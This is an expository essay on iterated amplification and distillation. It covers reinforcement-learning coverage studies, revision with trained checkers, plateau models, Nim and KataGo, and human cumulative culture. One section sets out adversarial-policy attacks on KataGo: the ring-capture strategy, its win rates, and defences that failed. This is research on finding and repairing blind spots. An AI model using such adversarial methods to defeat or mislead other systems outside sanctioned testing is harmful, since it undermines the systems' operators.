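A visible crossing can also result from how the models were measured. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, the statistician Chen Yang (2026) re-examined nine public models at the usual limits on answer length. Only one met his statistical standard for a crossing, and only narrowly. It no longer met the standard after he corrected for the number of comparisons. The length limit alone could change the result. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 30.6% of its answers, compared with 12.2% for its trained version, and their curves did not cross. The curves did cross with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

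Yang then tested models on 1,060 fresh competition problems with the longer limit. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at large k, while two with 7 billion showed no clear loss.

One of the smaller models was ProRL, whose developers, Liu and colleagues, had argued in 2025 that longer training across varied subjects lets a model solve problems its base model cannot. In Yang's test, ProRL raised accuracy with one attempt from 60% to 72%, but with 128 attempts it scored 2.1 points lower than its base model. This is evidence against the claim in competition mathematics, but the test did not cover every subject in ProRL's training.

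The small difference in coverage is the net result of gains and losses. ProRL failed to solve 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once, but it solved about 11 that the base model had not. Those 11 may be discoveries, but the base model could also have missed them by chance, since a problem with a success rate of 0.5% has a 53% chance of remaining unsolved after 128 attempts.

Training also had very different effects on problems that began equally hard. The base model solved two contest problems in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, ProRL solved one 105 times and never solved the other. When the trained models could no longer solve a problem, they usually gave the same wrong answer repeatedly. Even when Yang gave ProRL the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to several such problems from another test, it finished only 17% of its attempts correctly.

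*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theoretical reason for such losses. It treats training as a shift of probability among strategies that a model uses across many problems. Suppose 70 problems need method A, 30 need method B, and a model picks each method half the time. Always picking A raises accuracy from 50% to 70%, but reduces coverage with ten attempts from 99.9% to 70%. The paper's theorem applies once strategies have specialised in this way. A model that learnt to recognise which method each problem needs could avoid the trade-off.

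In Yang's largest experiment, four versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning solved fewer problems than the base model once each had more than about 200 attempts per problem. At 4,096 attempts, they trailed by only 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. This supports sharpening with a small loss of coverage more than a drastic narrowing of ability. A version trained on written reference solutions solved 24 more problems than the base model, though it again had outside help.

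### New skills from old ones

Sharpening small steps can produce something that looks like discovery on a long problem. Suppose a solution needs ten steps and the base model has a 30% chance of getting each one right. Its chance of completing all ten is about one in 170,000. If training raises the chance of each step to 90%, the chance of completing all ten rises to about 35%. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this kind of argument to claim that practice on solvable steps can produce chains of reasoning absent from the base model.

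The calculation assumes that the model already knows how to put the steps together. According to *Select and Improve* (2026), Yuan and colleagues showed in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. But in its own experiments with chains of algebra problems, *Select and Improve* found that reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems improved performance substantially if the model had first seen examples with two linked problems. Without those examples, the same training brought no improvement, even though the model could solve the individual problems.

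Training on short combinations can carry over to longer ones. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems did better on chains of three than models trained on single problems. Average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model.

Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, traced the process in Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. They drew each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Training helped the model handle more numbers, as well as tree shapes it had not seen in training. The model learnt shallow, balanced trees before deep, lopsided ones, and it remained unreliable on some of the lopsided ones.

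Other tests show how limited this transfer can be. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of generated mathematics problems, models often exceeded 69% accuracy on two skills they had practised separately but failed when a problem required both. On problems that needed a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practising combined tasks also improved the separate skills, but that practising only the separate skills might not be enough for combined tasks.

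Together, the experiments make discovery by recombination plausible when training includes some examples of combining. But most of the experiments measure average accuracy, so the base model might still have found the same solutions in many more attempts.

### Revision guided by feedback

Revision can also reach answers that independent attempts rarely produce, if the feedback is good enough. Wu and Raghunathan (2026) noticed in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* that a model often finds a mistake more easily when it can compare an attempt with a correct solution. They had Qwen3-8B criticise attempts while seeing the correct solution, then trained a second copy to give the same feedback without seeing the solution. At test time, the second copy either accepted an answer or explained what was wrong, and the answering model could revise for up to 20 rounds.

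The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on about 150 "hardest" mathematics problems, which it had failed in all 32 attempts, and about as many "hard" ones, which it had solved less than 20% of the time. With the trained checker, it scored 5.5% on the hardest set and 27.4% on the hard set. Qwen3-32B, which is four times as large, scored 2.7% and 17.8% without revision. On the hardest questions in a science benchmark, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 1.5% to 21.0%.

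Putting feedback into training produced the more surprising result. Wu and Raghunathan took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning and trained it further with rounds of criticism and revision. Rewards still depended on whether the final answer was correct. The model's accuracy on the first attempt, without a checker, rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard ones. The same amount of additional ordinary reinforcement learning brought no gain.

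Most of this gain did not depend on the reference solutions. When the model criticised its own work without seeing a reference solution, its first-attempt accuracy on the two sets combined rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained checker.

Wu and Raghunathan conclude that revision goes beyond sharpening. With the fully trained system, coverage generally rose over the first ten rounds. For two of their three answering models, revision also beat choosing among an equal number of independent answers. This is good evidence that feedback changes which answers a model is likely to reach, and that training had not hit a permanent limit.

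It is weaker evidence for discovery as defined here. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 19% chance of failing 32 times in a row, so repeated sampling may easily have solved some of the "hardest" problems. The comparison with choosing among answers also depends on how well the checker chooses. A direct test would be to run the original model thousands of times on the problems that revision solved.

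### What pass@k leaves out

Coverage can overstate a model's ability when answers are easy to guess. If an answer must be a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing has a 12% chance of finding it in 128 attempts and a 98% chance in 4,096. Guessing probably helps base models more, because their answers vary more. In Yang's experiments, a base model gave an average of 18 different final answers to each problem over 256 attempts, while the versions trained by reinforcement learning gave about four.

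A right answer can also follow from wrong reasoning. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and, after the researchers excluded an ambiguous case, to five of six problems from a harder contest. Lucky guesses therefore do not explain most of the base models' successes on these problems, but the samples are small. Yang cites a competing analysis by Wen and colleagues, who count an attempt as correct only if its reasoning is also valid and argue that reinforcement learning improves that reasoning.

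The test can also hide a large practical gain. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt from one in a thousand to one in two. The base model already has a 98% chance of finding the answer within 4,096 attempts, so coverage at that number barely changes. But if an attempt costs 10 cents, the expected cost of a solution falls from $100 to 20 cents. The difference is even greater if nobody can check the answers.

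Training that cuts the number of attempts a model needs by a factor of a thousand could matter as much as giving it a new ability. The improved model might find solutions in a thousand attempts that would have taken the base model a million, and several rounds of sharpening could then lead to discovery. This only works if training also raises the success rate on problems the model almost never solves, and a loss of variety does the most harm on those problems.

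### Variety and the next round

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a problem the model never solves gives it no reward to learn from. If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 0.001, a group of eight attempts includes a success only 0.8% of the time. If one round of training lowers p to 0.00001, the next round would need an average of 12,500 such groups for one success. The model also learns little from problems it always solves.

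On WebShop, the base model had both successes and failures on 87.6% of tasks, while the released model had both on 30.0%. Another round of training on such tasks would have about a third as many to learn from. Sampling more randomly may not be enough to restore them. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as varied as the base model's, its coverage was still lower than the base model's.

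Training can instead give more weight to problems that the model rarely solves. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) discusses methods that train directly for coverage, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The benefit of a small increase in the success rate p is then proportional to k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, this is about 5.6 for a problem with a 5% success rate and less than one millionth for one with a 90% success rate. Ordinary training, which aims to raise the success rate of a single attempt, would value the same increase equally on both problems.

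Oh and colleagues vary the randomness instead, using more on hard problems and less on easy ones. In two settings where a model learnt to act with tools, this improved both single-attempt accuracy and coverage over many attempts, compared with fixed randomness.

Not every cycle loses variety, either. Coverage rose in the video-game experiment by Zhou and colleagues, perhaps because returning to the original model in each round kept it from settling into the patterns of the previous round.

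## Where the cycle stops improving

In most of the training runs described so far, improvement eventually slowed or stopped. A plateau can have several causes that call for different remedies. A program that searches too little may need only more compute, but one that never encounters a certain kind of position can train for years without learning to play it.

### Gain and loss

Suppose that a single number, q, measures a system's quality. In each round, amplification adds a gain, g(q), and distillation loses an amount, d, because the successor is an imperfect copy of the amplified system. The next version's quality is

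q + g(q) − d,

so progress stops where g(q) = d. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, described AlphaGo Zero in a similar way. Search raises the program's ability and retraining lowers it, and the program got stronger because search added more than retraining lost.

The gain usually shrinks as a system improves, because search finds fewer mistakes to correct. As an illustration with invented numbers, let g(q) = 200(1 − q/1000). Search then adds 200 points to a beginner and nothing to a system at 1000. A system that starts at zero would progress as follows:

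| Loss per round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Stops at | With search at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 504 | 669 | 741 | 750 | 800 |
| 25 | 588 | 781 | 865 | 875 | 900 |

When the cycle stops improving, search still beats the distilled system, but distillation loses the gain. In the first row, search then raises the system from 750 to 800 in every round, and distillation brings it back to 750. If distillation were perfect, the cycle would stop only where search added nothing. The large gap between AlphaGo Zero's final network and the full program with search therefore does not show that more rounds would have helped.

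Making search twice as useful at every level would also move the stopping point from 750 to 875. Extra search can therefore make up for a poor learner, but it often takes a lot of computation, as it did for AlphaProof. Neither remedy can take the system past 1000, and checker errors or a loss of variety can lower that limit.

A single number also doesn't show which abilities distillation loses. AlexMennen argued that some damage to a system's intended goal during distillation is acceptable if the next round of amplification repairs it. The same is true of damage to ability, but programs for Nim and Go have made mistakes that the next search did not repair.

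### A rule the network could not learn

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from heaps. A player may take any number of counters, but only from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, write each heap as a sum of fours, twos and ones, and count how often each appears. For heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
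| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If every total is even, the player to move loses against perfect play. Any move makes at least one total odd, and the opponent can always make them all even again. Suppose the player removes the heap of three. The opponent takes one counter from the heap of two, which leaves 1, 1, 4 and 4, and can then copy every move in the matching heap.

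Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, which they revised in January 2026, trained an AlphaZero-style program to play Nim. The smallest board started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, and the larger boards added heaps of 11 and 13. They measured how often the value network correctly predicted whether the player to move was winning:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Simulations per move | Value network's accuracy |
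|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | About 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% |

Even the 90% accuracy is weak evidence of learning. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions on the smallest board are losses for the player to move, so a network that always predicted a win would do as well. The policy network gives clearer evidence of learning with five heaps, where it picked the best move far more often than chance and gave the winning opening move a probability of 97.9%, but it did hardly better than chance with seven heaps.

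Nim is hard for a network because no part of the board gives a useful hint by itself. A Go player who is ahead on most of the board is probably ahead overall, so a network can start with a rough judgement and refine it. In Nim, one hidden heap can make the position impossible to judge, even when all the others are visible. Self-play also adds wrong labels to the training data, because a weak player often loses from a winning position, which is then labelled as lost. Zhou and Riis report from earlier work that even a modest share of wrong labels can leave a network no better than chance at learning odd-or-even rules like Nim's.

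Once both networks' outputs were little better than guesses, they could not usefully guide the search. On the seven-heap starting board, the policy gave nearly equal probabilities to all 49 moves, and the value network rated the resulting positions as roughly even. After more than 4 million simulations, taking 7 counters from the heap of 11 and taking 11 from the heap of 13, both winning moves, had each received only about 1% of the visits, compared with 2% under an equal division. The search therefore produced poor targets for the next policy, and the games were played too badly to give the next value network reliable results.

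A more ordinary program could have solved this board by working backwards from the empty board and labeling every position as won or lost, which would take at most 32 million move checks. This method is impractical for a board with 50 heaps built in the same way, which has about 3 × 10⁷⁹ positions, but the odd-or-even rule handles either board almost instantly.

A policy that is confidently wrong can harm the search as much as one that guesses. In a five-heap Nim position with 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 counters, the policy gave a losing move a probability of 97.4%. The search tried the only winning move once in its first 65,536 simulations and about nine times in 4 million. Zhou and Riis describe a similar failure in a chess game, where Leela Chess Zero searched over a million positions and missed a forced checkmate in five moves. A conventional chess search would typically find it almost instantly.

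On seven heaps, the program's rating against its own earlier versions rose until about the 420th of 500 training rounds, even though the program had learnt little. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish a *champion*, which wins from the usual starting position, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in any legal position. A champion can memorize a few openings and steer the game towards positions it knows.

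### Testing whether the network was to blame

In one of two controlled experiments on the five-heap board, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with lookup tables that stored a separate policy and value for each position, and left the rest of training unchanged. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice that of the policy network. This suggests that the search was producing useful targets but the network could not generalize from them. The value table did no better than the value network, so this experiment does not explain the value network's poor performance.

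The other experiment used the same networks but changed the game. Each player could take counters only from certain heaps, so the best strategy was always to take one counter at a time and make the supply last. The policy network learnt this within ten rounds. The result shows that the program and its representation of the board could work. But the new game was also much easier in other ways, since the right number to take never changed, so the result is weaker evidence about the odd-or-even rule.

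Zhou and Riis show where one kind of learner stopped improving, and they do not claim that every AlphaZero-style program must fail at Nim. Their small network read the heaps in order, although the order does not affect the game. They did not test the Gumbel version of the search or networks designed to ignore order.

### Faults that self-play did not expose

In Go, the networks learn most of what they need and become far stronger than any human, but they can still have serious weaknesses in positions that self-play rarely reaches. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source program that learns by an improved version of the AlphaZero method.

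The *adversary* is an opponent trained by playing against a fixed copy of KataGo. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, and it was trained only on its own moves. The best adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that closes into a ring, then captures the whole group. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture.

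An adversary trained to beat the Go program KataGo won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the strongest KataGo network of 2022. In those games KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make it much stronger than the best humans. With 10 million positions per move, which would take over an hour on a fast home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The adversary used about 14% as much training compute as KataGo, and human amateurs can beat the adversary.

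One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learnt the strategy from the game records. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose.

According to *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion, rings were too rare in self-play for KataGo's network to learn a general way of judging them. KataGo's developers then started a few tenths of a percent of training games from positions with rings. Within two months, the network's judgements of many of these positions had changed dramatically, and they were still improving. So the cycle had stopped improving the network's judgement of rings even though the network could still learn more about them.

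Go programs had trouble with rare shapes before anyone attacked KataGo. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that earlier programs of this kind almost completely failed on Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a composed Go problem, because its unusual shapes led them to miss key moves.

### Three attempted repairs

The added positions stopped the original attack. When Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, however, it won 47% of its games against the repaired network at 4,096 positions per move, using a slightly different ring. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly:

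- *More training on known attacks.* By May 2024, KataGo had trained on many more positions with rings. A new adversary still won 56% of its games against the latest network, which examined 65,536 positions per move. It used a larger, more elongated ring.
- *Repeated attack and defence.* The researchers trained KataGo against an adversary, trained a new adversary against the result, and repeated this for nine rounds. The final KataGo network usually beat the adversaries it had trained against, but the last adversary won 42% of its games at 65,536 positions per move.
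- *A different network.* KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might make it hard to recognise a large ring. The researchers trained a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant points directly. At 65,536 positions per move, it lost 78% of its games to an adversary that also used rings.

The repeated training did make attacks harder. Another new adversary won 81% of its games against the final network when that network examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, more search also weakened an attack on a December 2023 network, reducing the adversary's win rate from 65% at 4,096 positions per move to 27% at 65,536.

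A lack of examples cannot fully explain these failures, because the networks kept failing on rings of new sizes and arrangements after training on many examples, while people can easily tell a novice how to defend against them. Tseng and colleagues think that playing only against an identical opponent may discourage exploration and trap a network in a wrong method of judging whether stones are safe. A learner that generalized better would need fewer attacks to correct its method.

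KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes training to fix blind spots as ongoing through 2025. The release notes *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) list an experimental feature from October 2025. When a user explores a line of play and KataGo finds a move it had missed, the feature makes the search far more likely to find that move if the user goes back to an earlier position. This improves analysis of the current game, but the feature is off by default and does not retrain the network. The May 2026 release added experimental training of transformers. KataGo's developers do not claim in either source to have eliminated the weakness to rings.

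### When no attempt succeeds

The example with gains and losses assumed that search helps a beginner most. But if a beginner never succeeds, search produces nothing to learn from. Suppose instead that the gain per round is g(q) = 0.8q(1 − q/1000), which is zero at q = 0 and largest at q = 500. With a loss of 50 per round, gain and loss are equal at about 67 and again at about 933. A system that starts between these values climbs towards 933, but one that starts below 67 loses more than it gains each round and gets worse.

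Wang and colleagues faced this problem when they trained their adversary. It started with random weights and would have lost almost every game to a strong opponent, so they first trained it against an early version of KataGo that did not search. When the adversary won often enough, they replaced its opponent with a later version, and eventually let the strongest version search up to 131,072 positions per move. KataGo's training method also has the network predict details such as who will control each point on the board, so the adversary could learn from the games it lost too.

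Intermediate opponents can greatly reduce the number of games a beginner needs to reach a first win against a strong opponent. Suppose there are five levels of opponent, and a beginner's chance of winning falls by a factor of 100 at each level, to one in 10 billion against the strongest. If learning to beat each opponent raises the chance of beating the next to 1%, the first wins at all five levels take about 500 games in total, plus the games needed for training at each level.

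More copies would also help if successes were rare, but not if the success rate were zero. Repeated failures can look the same in both cases. Astra failed repeatedly on most of the Erdős conjectures, so it had no proofs of them to learn from, and we cannot tell from those failures whether another thousand attempts would have produced one.

### When feedback is slow or expensive

A system that can succeed may still improve slowly because each lesson takes too much compute. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues used 18 times as much compute to find attacks as to train KataGo to resist them. At that ratio, eliminating the compute used for defence would save only about 5% of the total. Finding attacks with a tenth of the compute would allow almost seven times as many rounds for the same total.

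Faster computers or more of them can relieve this kind of bottleneck, because both the attacks and the games run on computers, but they don't shorten a physical experiment. Suppose a system designs batteries, and each round takes one day of computation followed by a 30-day test of battery life. A computer a thousand times as fast would shorten each round from 31 days to just over 30. A thousand copies of the system with enough test equipment could try a thousand designs at once, but they would still complete only about 12 rounds a year.

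The system could learn more from each test, or predict results with a simulation and test only the most promising designs. A simulation would let the system run many rounds in a day, but the simulation would be an inexact checker, and training could exploit its errors until the next physical test revealed them.

### What would restart progress

The likely effect of each remedy depends on why progress stopped:

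| Cause | More speed | More copies | A better learner | Outside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation loses as much as search gains | Yes, if deeper search finds better answers | Yes, if a checker can select or combine their work | Yes, by reducing the loss | Can help, but is not essential |
| The network cannot learn the pattern, as in Nim | Only if the problem is small enough to solve exhaustively | Only if the problem is small enough to solve exhaustively | Yes | Yes, if the program can apply a rule it is given |
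| Training omits important cases, as in Go | Partly, by correcting some mistakes during play | Yes, if some copies look for unfamiliar cases | Partly, by needing fewer examples | Yes, though new variants may still succeed |
| No attempt succeeds | Only if success is possible but rare | Only if success is possible but rare | Yes, if it can build on easier problems | Yes, through easier problems, hints or partial credit |
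| Feedback is slow or expensive | Yes for computation, but hardly for physical tests | Yes, where tests can run side by side | Yes, by learning more from each test | Yes, if others already have the results |

A system can get new information from a weaker player. The adversary that exposed KataGo's weakness had less training than KataGo and lost to amateurs. It played by the same rules and learnt by a similar method, but its goal was to beat one particular opponent. Copies of a system could likewise supply one another with the examples they lack by deliberately looking for each other's mistakes. Nine rounds of this were not enough to protect KataGo. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger and more varied set of attacks might be enough, but finding them would require more efficient ways to train adversaries.

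## Human science as accumulated and compressed effort

People have run something like this cycle for thousands of years, with research as the search, testing as the check and teaching as the distillation. Their brains have barely changed in that time. Many researchers look for an answer, most of their ideas fail, and the few that hold up against experiment, proof or criticism go into textbooks. A student then learns in weeks what took the discoverers decades, and can start new work from there.

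### The area under a curve

The area under y = x² between 0 and 1 shows how much effort teaching can save. Before calculus, a mathematician could cut the area into n thin strips and add them up, which gives

(1² + 2² + … + n²) / n³ = (n + 1)(2n + 1) / (6n²).

As n grows, this approaches 1/3. The calculation needs a formula for the sum of the first n squares, and the curve y = x³ needs another for cubes. The Italian mathematician Bonaventura Cavalieri, who used a related method, published the result for x² in 1635 and had reached the ninth power by 1647.

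A student who knows calculus needs only one rule to find the area under x^k between 0 and 1. The derivative of x^(k+1)/(k+1) is x^k, so the area is 1/(k+1). For the ninth power it is 1/10, which takes a few seconds to work out, and the hundredth power is no harder. The student doesn't have to repeat the separate arguments for each power, or the attempts that failed.

The quick answer depends on years of preparation. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) compared the dates of mathematical discoveries with the ages at which British students learn them. Students learn arithmetic, which dates from about 2000 BC, at 5 to 7, algebra at 11 to 14, and calculus at 16 to 18. They learn measure theory, which dates from around 1900, in a master's degree at about 22. They therefore cover about 3,900 years of mathematics in about 17 years, but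 by then they have learned almost nothing discovered since 1900.

### Cumulative culture

*Cumulative culture* is knowledge and technology that people improve over generations until it exceeds what any one person could have invented. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares it to a ratchet, because each improvement stays in place while people work on the next. Mesoudi describes it as apparently unique to humans, but Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, cite evidence that birds' homing also becomes more efficient over generations.

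The ratchet slips if people copy badly. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modelled this with a population of N people who each try to copy the most skilled member of the previous generation. A typical copy falls short of the original by α, but copies vary by an amount β, and a lucky few are better than the original. Average skill then changes in each generation by

β(0.577 + ln N) − α.

The first term is the gain from having many people try, and the second is the loss in copying. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the values Mesoudi uses, a population of 100 improves by about 0.06 per generation, while a population of 30 or fewer gets worse.

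### Passing on a difficult method

In *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested how well people pass on a method that is hard to explain. They recruited 3,450 people online and arranged them into 20 populations of 12 generations. Each person had to put six images into a hidden order by comparing two at a time. A pair in the wrong order swapped places, and people earned more for using fewer comparisons.

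The first generation worked alone. Later participants in ten of the populations could see the scores of the previous generation's members before choosing whom to learn from, while those in the other ten could not.

Two methods became common. *Selection sort* goes through all 15 pairs of the six images in a fixed sequence. *Gnome sort* compares neighbours, moves an image back until a comparison produces no swap, then returns to where it left off. If the images start in random order, gnome sort takes about 11 comparisons on average and sometimes only five, but it is harder to teach because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

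At the start, 16% of people used selection sort and 13% used gnome sort. Selection sort came to dominate nine out of ten populations without visible scores. Gnome sort dominated eight out of ten populations where people could see the scores, and more than half of the last two generations there used it. People working alone averaged 0.33 on a scale with a theoretical maximum of 1. The last four generations averaged 0.43 without visible scores and 0.51 with them.

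The visible scores served as a checker that made up for very unreliable teaching. About 65% of the people who learnt from a high scorer did not become high scorers themselves, but the method survived because the next generation could use the scores to find the minority who had mastered it. In a follow-up experiment, people who practised alone for as many trials as four generations did worse than the populations with visible scores, though better than those without them.

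### Improvement without understanding

People can also improve a technology without learning why it works. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes an experiment in which students moved weights along the four spokes of a wheel to make it roll down a track faster. The students worked in chains of five. Each had five tries, and all but the first saw the previous student's last two settings and scores. Over 14 chains, average speed rose from 124 to 146 metres an hour, out of a maximum of about 154. Scores on a ten-question test of what makes such a wheel fast stayed at about 4.5.

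In another 14 chains, students could also pass on a written theory, but their wheels improved no faster. Two factors matter, how far the weights are from the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass is, and most theories left out at least one. Students who inherited a theory about one factor tried a narrower range of wheels and understood the other factor less well.

Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American that the students had some understanding, though an imperfect one, since they avoided settings that were bad in both respects. Still, most of the improvement passed down the chains as settings rather than explanations. A network trained on a search's visit counts also learns from results without explanations.

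### Generations of artificial learners

Cook and colleagues tried the same process with artificial agents. The agents had to discover a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals on a grid in the right order, or find a short route between cities whose positions they could not fully see. A new agent could watch the best member of the previous generation, but the chance of seeing that older agent fell steadily from 100% to zero, so the new agent eventually had to act alone. The agents earned rewards only for doing the task, not for imitation.

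On the tasks where the comparison was possible, several generations did better than one agent with the same total experience. On the digit task, when each generation trained a new network, two generations were enough to beat a lone agent trained for as long as five. The lone agent seems to have settled too early on what it learnt first, whereas each new generation started from random weights. Resetting part of a lone agent's network also helped, and combining resets with generations worked best.

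In one version of the experiment, agents first learnt how to learn from others by watching a demonstrator that made deliberate mistakes. When the demonstrator was too accurate, the agents came to depend on copying and explored too little, so later generations made less progress. When it was too erratic, the agents did not learn how to learn from others at all.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Human Go players have learnt from discoveries made by a machine. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, used KataGo to judge over 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. They compared KataGo's estimate of the player's chance of winning after each move with its estimate for the best move it could find. Move quality changed little for 66 years,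 then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016 and other superhuman programs appeared over the following year.

Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Before 2016, the first new move in a game was on average 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves. Afterwards, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which closed most of the gap.

Some players must have memorized the programs' favourite openings, but memorization cannot fully explain the improvement. About 60% of the professionals' moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and those moves improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although 99% of games had left every known sequence by move 21. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) reports that observing a program's reasoning process seems to improve human decisions, which would fit with players learning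 general lessons from that reasoning.

The evidence compares play before and after 2016, so it cannot rule out other causes. It also relies on KataGo to evaluate play, so professionals who adopted the program's mistaken judgements, such as those about rings of stones, would have appeared to improve. Even so, the timing makes it likely that people absorbed some of what the programs had found by search. Researchers have attempted a similar transfer in chess by teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters.

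### A lifetime of learning

Teaching costs much less than discovery, but each generation has more to learn than the last. Mesoudi added this to Henrich's model by making the copying loss grow with the skill to be copied, z. Progress then stops at

z = β(0.577 + ln N) / α.

With the earlier values, this is about 1.3. Multiplying the population by a million, as Bostrom imagined for MegaEarth, would raise it only to about 4.8. Halving α, the difficulty of learning, would double it. In this model, making knowledge about four times easier to learn would therefore raise it more than multiplying the population by a million would.

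Mesoudi's more detailed model gives everyone a lifetime budget of 1,000 units of effort. Learning an existing idea costs 5 units and trying out a new one costs 10, and about half of the new ideas fail. Someone who has learnt s existing ideas has 1,000 − 5s units left, enough for about (1,000 − 5s)/20 successful new ones. A simplified version that follows the average person gives these results:

| Ideas known after | 1 generation | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | Limit |
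|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning costs 5 units | 50 | 88 | 153 | 189 | 199 | 200 |
| Learning costs 2.5 units | 50 | 94 | 195 | 295 | 372 | 400 |

The limit is a fixed point, at which learning old ideas takes all the available effort and leaves none for new ones. Mesoudi also let the required effort fall as knowledge grew, to represent inventions such as printing and better research methods. Knowledge then grew slowly at first, then quickly, and still reached a limit, because learning always required some effort.

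In Mesoudi's simulations, populations that copied the best version of each idea reached a higher limit than those that copied everything the most successful person knew. Copying everything from a great scientist can spread bad ideas along with good ones, and Mesoudi suggests Newton's alchemy as a possible example.

The limit depends on an assumption about how people learn. *Cultural evolution by capital accumulation* notes that in many other models, people learn faster when there is more left to learn. If their speed is proportional to what remains, a student learns the same share of all knowledge in a given time, however much there is, and learning time sets no limit. The paper adds that there is no general reason to expect learning to speed up this way. It seems especially doubtful in mathematics, where a student has to learn the subjects roughly in order.

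### The burden of knowledge

In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) looked for signs that inventors needed to learn more over time, using about 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, although Jones could find ages for only a quarter of the inventors he looked up. Solo inventors became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents.

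Larger teams might only mean that collaboration had become easier, but Jones's strongest evidence is the combination of later starts and narrower expertise. If existing knowledge had not become harder to master, people who spent longer learning should have known more fields. Mesoudi cites another of Jones's analyses, in which the peak age for major discoveries and inventions rose from about 32 in 1900 to 38 in 2000.

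Inventors can cope with the burden of knowledge by dividing it among themselves. Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor designed the architecture of the first microprocessor but did not know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin to do that. In Bostrom's terms, science has come to depend more on collective intelligence, as each expert masters a smaller share of what the group knows.

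The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured how much economic growth research produces. According to a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2018), US research productivity halves every 13 years. To keep growth in income per person constant, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years, a 16-fold increase over 52 years.

The essay *against the burden of knowledge* replies that a new theory can make old knowledge unnecessary. When Kepler replaced circular orbits with ellipses, astronomers no longer needed to learn the earlier systems of circles upon circles. Kepler already knew those systems well, so it was mostly his successors who benefited. Jones also accepts that a scientific revolution could lighten the burden, but he found no sign in his data that this had happened often enough to reverse the trend.

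Better notation has the same effect. In the ninth century, al-Khwarizmi wrote in words that a square and ten roots equal thirty-nine. A student now writes x² + 10x = 39, adds 25 to both sides to get (x + 5)² = 64, and finds x = 3. The symbols turn a verbal argument into a few routine steps that also work for other numbers.

*against the burden of knowledge* also questions what the fall in research productivity measures. Ideas may be as easy to find as before but harder to turn into products, or research institutions may waste the extra money. Bloom's figures for the whole economy cannot separate these causes. Jones's patent data are more direct evidence of how much researchers must learn, but they don't show how much of the fall this explains.

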